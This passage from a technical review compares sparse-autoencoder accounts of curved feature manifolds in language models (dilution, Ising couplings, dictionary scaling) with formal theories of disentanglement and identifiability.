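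Unrelated manifolds shared latents when few latents were active, and each manifold was diluted when many were. Capture scores peaked in between, at about four active latents. This is surprisingly low, since the manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average and capturing four of them should take about ten latents. A peak at ten would also fit better with another of their results, that the clearest groups of latents appeared with 8 to 16 active. The test is easier than a real network in one respect. The 48 flat spaces have a total of 126 dimensions and just fit in the 128 available, so superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it doesn't arise.

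Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They kept only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance, then selected latents one at a time to reconstruct the shapes for concepts such as colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. The reconstruction kept improving well past $k$ latents before it levelled off. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute these manifolds. The result is an average over concepts and architectures, so some autoencoders may still capture some concepts.

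Individual latents responded smoothly to limited ranges of values, with overlaps between neighbours. The latents for years fit this pattern less well. Some carry information about the decade, but others fire once every ten years, on a particular final digit. A final-digit latent responds in ten separate parts of the twentieth century, so it is local only on a circle with period ten, like the circles that Llama uses for addition. The apparent single, diluted curve of years may therefore partly be two features, the decade and the final digit.

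The researchers also compared the autoencoders with each other. Their dictionary directions matched poorly, but their latents' combined activity gave very similar coordinates on a given manifold. This supports the idea that some of the disagreement between training runs comes from dividing the same shapes differently.

### Finding the latents that belong together

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers have to find the whole group. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. This works for neighbours on a tiled curve, but not for latents on opposite sides of a ring, which point in opposite directions. It also fails under capture, where the latents may be perpendicular axes.

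Co-activation avoids this problem because it depends on when latents fire, not on their directions. But latents for *December* and *snow* may fire together because people write about them together, and a latent that fires on everything co-occurs with every other latent. Co-activation also misses latents that tile the same curve under shattering, because they never fire together. The evidence that they belong together is instead that each excludes the others.

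To handle these cases, Bhalla and colleagues fit an *Ising model*, which physicists originally used for magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together given the activity of all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest. If *December* and *ski* fire together only because each tends to fire with *snow*, their coupling is zero although their activity is correlated. An algorithm then looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign, so it can find both latents that fire together and latents that exclude each other.

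The coupling removes only indirect associations. If two separate concepts are directly associated in text, their latents still have a non-zero coupling. Some architectures also allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, so one active latent can keep another inactive even when the two are unrelated.

The researchers took the three best latents each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, and tested which of five similarity measures separated the three groups. Cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths failed. Ising couplings worked well, but so did the much simpler probability that one latent fires given that another does. This comparison of nine preselected latents shows that co-activation is useful, but not that the Ising model is worth the extra effort. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping latents after training as a workaround, because the groups can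 only be as good as the tiling.

### Can one manifold use up the dictionary?

Larger dictionaries might simply tile the same curves more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study when this happens by treating training as a budget. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with $n_i$ latents, the best dictionary of $N$ latents minimises

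$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N.$$

This assumes that every latent serves one feature and that the features' subspaces are perpendicular, so it leaves out absorption. If all features are atomic, it is best to assign one latent to each of the $N$ most common features.

Adding latents can lower the sparsity penalty for a circle even when the reconstruction is already exact. Four latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct a unit circle exactly, but a point at 45 degrees needs two of them at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. A latent pointing straight at that point would reduce the penalty to 1. If the encoder could always combine the two nearest latents exactly, the average penalty would be 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss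 kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen.

Now suppose that the $i$-th most common feature has a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents bring the loss on any feature down to $n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that rare features are very rare, and a small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. In the best allocation, one more latent would be equally useful on every feature found so far, which makes $n_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as

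$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, a dictionary with a hundred times as many latents finds only about 17 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this slow growth. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all the others were atomic, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Circles are probably not the problem, because the excess penalty in the calculation above falls with the square of the number of latents, so $\beta$ is about 2. Higher-dimensional spheres are more worrying. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

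The value of $\alpha$ in real models is uncertain. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the frequency of latents fell with their rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which the researchers infer that $\alpha$ may be 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the exponent in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. Since a negative $\alpha$ is always below $\beta$, the measured exponents would suggest that real models are not in the bad regime, but only weakly, because latent frequencies need not match feature frequencies. A second estimate, which the researchers call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

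These spheres are all hollow, so the feature always has the same strength. In the result they consider most important, Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, and the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because a ReLU latent needs a threshold to respond to only a small region, and the right threshold depends on the feature's strength. Engels and colleagues found that strength does vary for weekdays, months and years, so sparse autoencoders may not keep using more and more latents to represent real manifolds.

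In Gemma Scope, few latents had an almost identical neighbour, whereas many would if they were crowded onto a small manifold. In one dictionary, the researchers checked the latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97 and found that those neighbours never fired. They leave open whether real autoencoders are in the bad regime.

The varying-strength experiments by Michaud and colleagues seem to conflict with the dilution in Llama, where concepts were spread over many more latents than they have dimensions. But Llama's curves bend through extra dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how this bending would affect their result. Real latents also represent several concepts at once, which their model rules out. So a dictionary could spread a manifold over dozens of latents without using most of its capacity on it.

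### What each architecture assumes

Following Hindupur and colleagues (2025), Bhalla and colleagues argue that every type of autoencoder rests on an implicit assumption about the geometry of concepts. They sampled points from the space around the weekday ring and recorded which latent fired most strongly at each point. The TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, divided the space by angle, while the autoencoder with the standard sparsity penalty divided it with flat boundaries. The borders between latents therefore depend partly on the method, so researchers should be careful about reading them as borders between concepts.

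A larger change is to treat dictionary entries as points, or landmarks, instead of directions. The strengths must be non-negative and sum to one, so every reconstruction is a weighted average of landmarks. Enough landmarks placed along a curve can reproduce its shape, including any loops. This works well for one manifold at a time but poorly when an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds. A text about a Tuesday in March has an activation that combines a weekday and a month, and each landmark must represent one such combination. Seven weekdays and twelve months would need 84 landmarks, whereas 19 directions are enough if the two features add. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and the second stays away from the origin, landmarks that cover their sum cannot lie close to the first manifold. SpaDE, a point-based autoencoder, explained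 only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations, compared with more than 85% for the direction-based autoencoders in the main tests. Bhalla and colleagues suggest giving each group of landmarks its own weights that sum to one, so that weekday and month could vary separately, but leave this to future work.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025) propose *bilinear* autoencoders for finding manifolds. A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums of the activation's entries. If $x$ and $y$ are the activation's perpendicular coordinates in a plane, one unit can compute $x^2$ and another $y^2$, and their sum is the squared length of the activation's projection onto that plane. For a weekday ring centred on the origin, this sum is the same for all seven days, so it could detect that a weekday is present without splitting the ring into seven pieces. Other units would still have to identify which day it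 is.

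## How do these accounts compare with models of disentanglement?

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers who wanted to divide a representation into meaningful parts mostly worked on *disentanglement*, usually with images. They assumed that a few *factors of variation*, such as an object's position, size and colour, generate each input. They wanted each factor to have its own part of the representation, so that changing only the object's size would change only the part for size. A factor is a feature with a value space, but the formal versions of disentanglement make different assumptions about that space than Modell and colleagues do.

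### Statistically independent factors

One version of disentanglement treats the factors as independent random variables, with $p(z)=p(z_1)\cdots p(z_d)$, and each input as some function of them. A network trained only on the inputs should then learn independent components. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this can't recover the factors without further assumptions, because other sets of equally independent factors can always explain the same inputs.

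Suppose size and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. Rotation doesn't change the joint normal distribution, so the two new factors are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both old ones. For example, an object with size 0.5 and brightness 0.84 has new factors 0.76 and 0.76, and lowering only its brightness to 0.5 changes both to 0.5. A generator can produce the same images from either pair of factors, so no amount of data can show which pair is real.

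The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a method may still succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to match the data. Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods do by training more than 12,000 models with six variants of the *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each input to a few numbers (ten in this study). The variants add penalties that encourage those numbers to be independent. The random seed and penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers could not identify the good models without labels for the true factors, and they found no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

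Sparse autoencoders also learn different features from different random seeds, but they make a much stronger assumption than the theorem does. The theorem allows any function from factors to inputs, whereas the linear representation hypothesis allows only sums of vectors. A classic result in *independent component analysis* (ICA) is that independent factors can be recovered from such sums if the factors aren't normally distributed. However, the standard result requires at least as many measurements as factors, and in superposition there are fewer.

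### Symmetries of the world

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) defines disentanglement through transformations instead of probabilities. A *group* is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, including the one that changes nothing. For example, moving a weekday forward by a whole number of days gives a group with seven members, because moving forward seven days returns to the same weekday. A *direct product* $G=G_1\times\cdots\times G_n$ combines several groups whose transformations don't affect each other, so we can apply transformations from different groups in any order.

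Let $W$ be the set of states of the world, and let $f$ map each state to a vector in the representation space $Z$, by way of whatever the network observes. The representation is disentangled with respect to a given product $G$ if it meets three conditions. First, every transformation $g$ in $G$ also acts on $Z$. Second, $f$ is *equivariant*:

$$g\cdot f(w)=f(g\cdot w).$$

Transforming the world and then representing it gives the same vector as representing it and then transforming the vector. Third, $Z$ splits into subspaces $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ such that

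$$(g_1,\dots,g_n)\cdot(z_1,\dots,z_n)=(g_1\cdot z_1,\dots,g_n\cdot z_n),$$

which means that each group moves only its own subspace. If every transformation acts on $Z$ as a matrix, the representation is *linearly* disentangled.

Their example is an object on an $N$-by-$N$ grid, with $N$ colours arranged in a circle. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite one, so horizontal position, vertical position and colour each have a group of $N$ steps. A linearly disentangled representation gives each its own plane and places value $k$ at

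$$\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{N}\Big).$$

One step to the right then rotates the first plane by $360/N$ degrees and leaves the other two unchanged. Higgins and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder on pictures of this world. It represented each factor along a straight axis instead, which kept the factors separate but did not preserve the wrapping.

This definition settled an old disagreement by allowing a factor's subspace to have any number of dimensions. Many measures of disentanglement penalised factors that took up more than one. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) also allows subspaces of any dimension. Some factors can't be divided further. For example, rotations in three dimensions don't split into a separate factor for each axis, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another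 gives a different result if we reverse the order.

Engels and colleagues' separability test also checks whether a feature can be divided, but its result for a map depends on which places the texts mention. Moving east and moving north are separate transformations regardless of which places those are.

The definition requires someone to supply a decomposition, and the group alone may allow several. The twelve-month cycle splits into a cycle of three and a cycle of four. Moving on by four months changes only the position in the cycle of three, and moving on by three months changes only the position in the cycle of four. Higgins and colleagues write that a cycle splits in this way whenever its length isn't prime, and give four as an example. This is a mistake, because a step of one in a cycle of four takes four repetitions to return to the start, while every element of a product of two cycles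 of two returns after at most two. The seven-day cycle doesn't split. A cycle of ten splits into two and five, and Llama uses circles of both periods for addition, but neither part of the twelve-month split seems like a natural factor. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural decomposition and leave finding it to later work.

### Days, years, trees and single points

If a feature has a metric, the obvious candidates for its symmetries are the reversible maps that preserve all distances. Higgins and colleagues don't require this, but without some such restriction, every reordering of the values would count as a symmetry.

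| Value space | Distance-preserving maps | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days on a circle | rotations and reflections | 14 |
| Seven equally distant days | all reorderings | 5,040 |
| Tree of working week and weekend | reorderings within each part | 240 |
| Years from 1900 to 1999 on a line | no change, and reversal | 2 |
| A tree with branches of one, two and three nodes | no change | 1 |
| A single point | no change | 1 |

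Groups describe the circle of days of the week well. Moving forward one day rotates the circle by about 51 degrees, and the seven rotations capture direction, which the metric does not. The distance from Monday to Thursday is the same as from Thursday to Monday, but moving forward three days and moving back three days are different rotations.

The years 1900 to 1999 have only one symmetry besides the identity, a reversal that swaps 1900 with 1999, and it is of little use. Moving forward by ten years isn't a symmetry, because it would take the 1990s out of the range. A defender of groups could extend the value space to all integers, where such shifts can always be undone. This fits well with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe for numbers, since adding one moves the linear coordinate by a fixed amount and turns each circle by a fixed angle. It fits GPT-2's representation of years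 less well, because the curve is stretched towards the end of the century, so ten years is a longer step in the 1980s than in the 1920s.

Trees are harder to describe with symmetry groups. The 240 symmetries of the weekday tree can exchange Monday with Friday but never with Saturday, so they don't relate the working week to the weekend. The most important step in a hierarchy, from *dog* up to *animal*, can't belong to a group because it also takes *cat* to *animal* and so can't be undone.

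An atomic feature has only one value, so there is no other value to transform it into. Its strength can be multiplied by any positive number, and these multiplications form a group, but they all leave a strength of zero unchanged. They can intensify Arabic in a text that already contains some, for example, but can't add it to a text that has none.

The choice of group also leaves much of the geometry undetermined, even for a circle. Turning by 103 degrees a day instead of 51 satisfies the definition just as well, although the order around the circle becomes Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Representing the days as seven perpendicular vectors also satisfies it. For any seven linearly independent vectors, some matrix takes each day to the next and Sunday back to Monday, so we would learn almost nothing from finding such a matrix in a language model with thousands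 of dimensions. The requirement is hard to meet only if the matrix must also preserve lengths and angles, because the similarity of two days can then depend only on how many days separate them. Karkada and colleagues assume the same symmetry for word counts.

A metric covers every row of the table and distinguishes the ring from the perpendicular vectors. But it doesn't specify which transformations matter, and assigning one metric to weekdays and another to months doesn't show that they are separate features.

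### Finding factors from curvature

A metric on the data as a whole can sometimes show which factors are separate. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) treats the data manifold as a product of smaller manifolds and recovers them from its curvature.

If you carry a horizontal arrow from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round, and back up to the pole, without ever turning it relative to the ground, it comes back rotated by 90 degrees. This effect is called *holonomy*. If the manifold is a product of two spheres, an arrow along the first sphere may come back rotated, but it still points along the first sphere. Georges de Rham proved the converse under certain conditions: if carrying arrows around loops never mixes some set of directions with the directions at right angles to it, then the manifold is a product and those directions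 belong to their own factor.

Checking every loop is impossible, so Pfau and colleagues' algorithm links neighbouring data points and searches for subspaces that, on average, stay unmixed along random walks. It separated the manifolds in artificial products of up to five. It also separated the orientation of a 3D rabbit model from the direction of the light, but only when the input preserved the distances between the true states.

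| What the algorithm received | Error |
|---|---|
| True orientation and light direction | 0.02 |
| The same, randomly rotated | 0.02 |
| The same, with each coordinate rescaled | 0.72 |
| The same, after a random linear map | 1.42 |
| Coordinates built from the true nearest neighbours | 0.37 |
| Pixels | 1.25 |
| Chance | 1.26 |

The error is the average angle between the recovered subspaces and the true ones. Applying the algorithm to the representations learned by a variational autoencoder gave an error of 1.30, no better than chance. Pfau and colleagues conclude that the method still needs a way to learn the right metric from raw data. Language models would have the same problem, since stretching a model's final layer changes distances without changing any prediction.

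The guarantee also requires every factor to have holonomy, meaning that an arrow carried around some loop comes back pointing in a different direction. Curves have none. If weekdays lie on one circle and months on another, together they form a flat surface, like a sheet of paper rolled into a tube, which has no holonomy either. Every direction on it looks like a possible factor, so the method can't separate weekday from month. Most of the shapes researchers have found in language models are curves, so the method is of little use there unless they find more spheres.

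### What training can recover

Locatello and colleagues' theorem does not rule out methods that use more than the inputs alone. *Identifiability* theorems specify what such methods recover, usually the true factors up to some simple transformation.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, study networks trained on pairs of related inputs, such as two altered copies of one photograph. The network has to give related inputs similar vectors and unrelated inputs dissimilar ones. Suppose the true state $z$ is a point on a unit hypersphere, with every point equally likely, and its partner $\tilde z$ has the probability density

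$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means closer pairs. With enough unrelated examples, training minimises the mismatch between this distribution and a similar one built from the network's own vectors. At the minimum the two agree, so the dot products between learned vectors match those between true states, up to scale. A map from a sphere to a sphere that preserves dot products is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

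This result is close to the isometry hypothesis of Modell and colleagues, who assume that similarity in the network follows distance between values and derive the match in path lengths from that. Zimmermann and colleagues instead derive the match from the training objective, assuming that how often two states occur together in the data depends only on the angle between them. On a circle, this assumption is the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume for words.

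A second theorem covers *convex bodies*, such as boxes, where the straight line between any two states stays inside the space. If the density falls exponentially with distance, the network recovers the states up to an *affine* map, which may rotate, stretch, skew and shift them. The guarantee can't be much stronger for straight-line distance, because rotating the axes leaves that distance unchanged. But rotation can change city-block distance, which is the sum of the distances moved along each axis. For example, a step of length 1 along one axis has length about 1.41 after a rotation of 45 degrees. For distances like this, the network recovers the individual factors up to order, sign and scale.

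In simulations with ten dimensions, a linear function of the learned vectors explained 99.4% of the variance in the true states when the assumptions held, and at least 98% in eleven settings that broke some of them. But it explained far less when the states as a whole were more tightly clustered than the related pairs, because related and unrelated inputs then look alike. Recovery of the separate factors was less robust. In an unbounded space, the score for recovering them fell from above 98% to between 44% and 60% when either the true pairs or the training objective had no preferred axes. Real pairs may differ more in some respects than in others. For example, two crops of a photograph may differ in an animal's position but not in its species. *InfoNCE* (2024), a later paper, extends the theory to such pairs.

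Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, show that ordinary class labels can be enough. They again put the true states on a hypersphere, this time clustered around one vector $v_c$ per class, with $p(z\mid c)\propto e^{\kappa\, v_c\cdot z}$. If all classes are equally common, the log-odds of class $a$ against class $b$ are $\kappa(v_a-v_b)\cdot z$. A classifier that scores each class with the dot product of a weight vector $w_c$ and the learned vector $f(x)$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, is optimal only if

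$$\beta\,(w_a-w_b)\cdot f(x)=\kappa\,(v_a-v_b)\cdot z$$

for every pair of classes. These equations are linear in both $f(x)$ and $z$. With enough classes in enough directions, they force $f(x)$ to be a linear function of $z$.

| Theorem | Value space | Training signal | Recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | independent factors | inputs only | arbitrary mixtures of factors |
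| Zimmermann and colleagues | hypersphere | related pairs | rotation, reflection, scale |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | convex body, any norm | related pairs | affine map |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | convex body, distance tied to the axes | related pairs | order, sign and scale of factors |
| Reizinger and colleagues | hypersphere | class labels | linear map |

A linear map can turn a circle into an ellipse and tilt perpendicular factors towards each other. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem therefore explains why linear probes work, but it doesn't guarantee separate factors or preserved distances. Nor does it help Pfau and colleagues' algorithm, which failed under a random linear map. Rotations don't affect the algorithm, but it can't split the spaces Zimmermann and colleagues assume, because a sphere counts as a single factor under Pfau and colleagues' criterion and a box is flat. So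 although one line of work needs a metric and the other recovers one, we can't simply combine them.

In simulations with class labels, linear recovery was nearly perfect in five dimensions (99.8%) but fell to 82% in twenty. It was 66% when the states were packed tightly around their class vectors. On standard image sets, networks trained only to name the category also learned other factors. In one set of car images, linear predictions of the camera's elevation had a correlation of 0.87 with the true value when made from the learned vectors, compared with 0.15 when made from the pixels. The researchers left out periodic factors such as orientation, which they expected might lie on a curved manifold, so these tests don't cover structures like the weekday ring.

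This work is the most direct attempt so far to connect identifiability with the linear representation hypothesis. A language model's output layer has the same form as their classifier, with tokens as classes, so the argument might carry over if the contexts that precede each token are distributed as it requires, but nobody has shown that they are. Reizinger and colleagues also suggest that their theory helps explain superposition, which seems doubtful because superposition needs more features than dimensions, and the true state in their theorem has only as many dimensions as the learned vector.

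### Factors that are always present

In the models of disentanglement, every factor has a value in every input. This holds for these image sets, where every picture has an object with a position and a size. But most features of text are absent from most texts. A sentence about tax law, for example, usually has no weekday. In Modell and colleagues' formula, the weekday feature then has strength zero and needs no value. A model of disentanglement could include "absent" as an eighth weekday, but it would have no place on the circle, and the seven-fold rotation would leave it unchanged.

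The scale differs too. The models that Locatello and colleagues trained represented each input with ten numbers, while dictionaries for language models have had millions of latents. Reserving a perpendicular subspace for every factor is feasible only at the smaller scale.

Features can also be easier to find when they are usually absent. If two features each appear independently in one text in ten, about 18% of texts contain exactly one of them. The activations for those texts lie along two lines, one for each feature, which reveal the features' directions. Locatello and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes a smooth probability density, and a feature that is usually exactly zero doesn't have one. This doesn't prove that the features can be recovered, because their values could still be scrambled in texts that contain both.

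Independence concerns the data, while interference concerns the vectors. "December" and "snow" often occur together, so they aren't independent, but if their vectors are perpendicular, a network can still read each without any error from the other. Conversely, two independent features will interfere if their vectors overlap and both are present. Modell and colleagues require only that interference be limited. A method that required independence would have to replace "snow" with something like "more snow than usual for the month", which is a worse description of what the text is about.

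### Learning from changes

Higgins and colleagues answer the impossibility theorem by arguing that an agent can act in the world and see what changes. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) goes further and argues that observation alone isn't enough. Pfau and colleagues' result is an exception to this, but only where the true metric is known and the factors are curved.

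This idea can be useful even if a language model doesn't act, because researchers can edit the text instead. Gupta and colleagues swapped weekdays in this way to correct for shifts caused by context, and similar edits could test for disentanglement. In sentences that mention both a weekday and a month, if the two are disentangled, changing the weekday should move the activation only within one subspace, and changing the month should move it only within another. The test requires neither independence nor a metric. It would work for atomic features and trees as well as circles, because an edit can add "Arabic" or replace *dog* with *animal* even though no group contains those steps.

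Even if the representation were cleanly separated, the model might not use the symmetry. Llama's representations of the months lie on a ring, so a rotation could move one month to another, but the model doesn't do calendar arithmetic this way.
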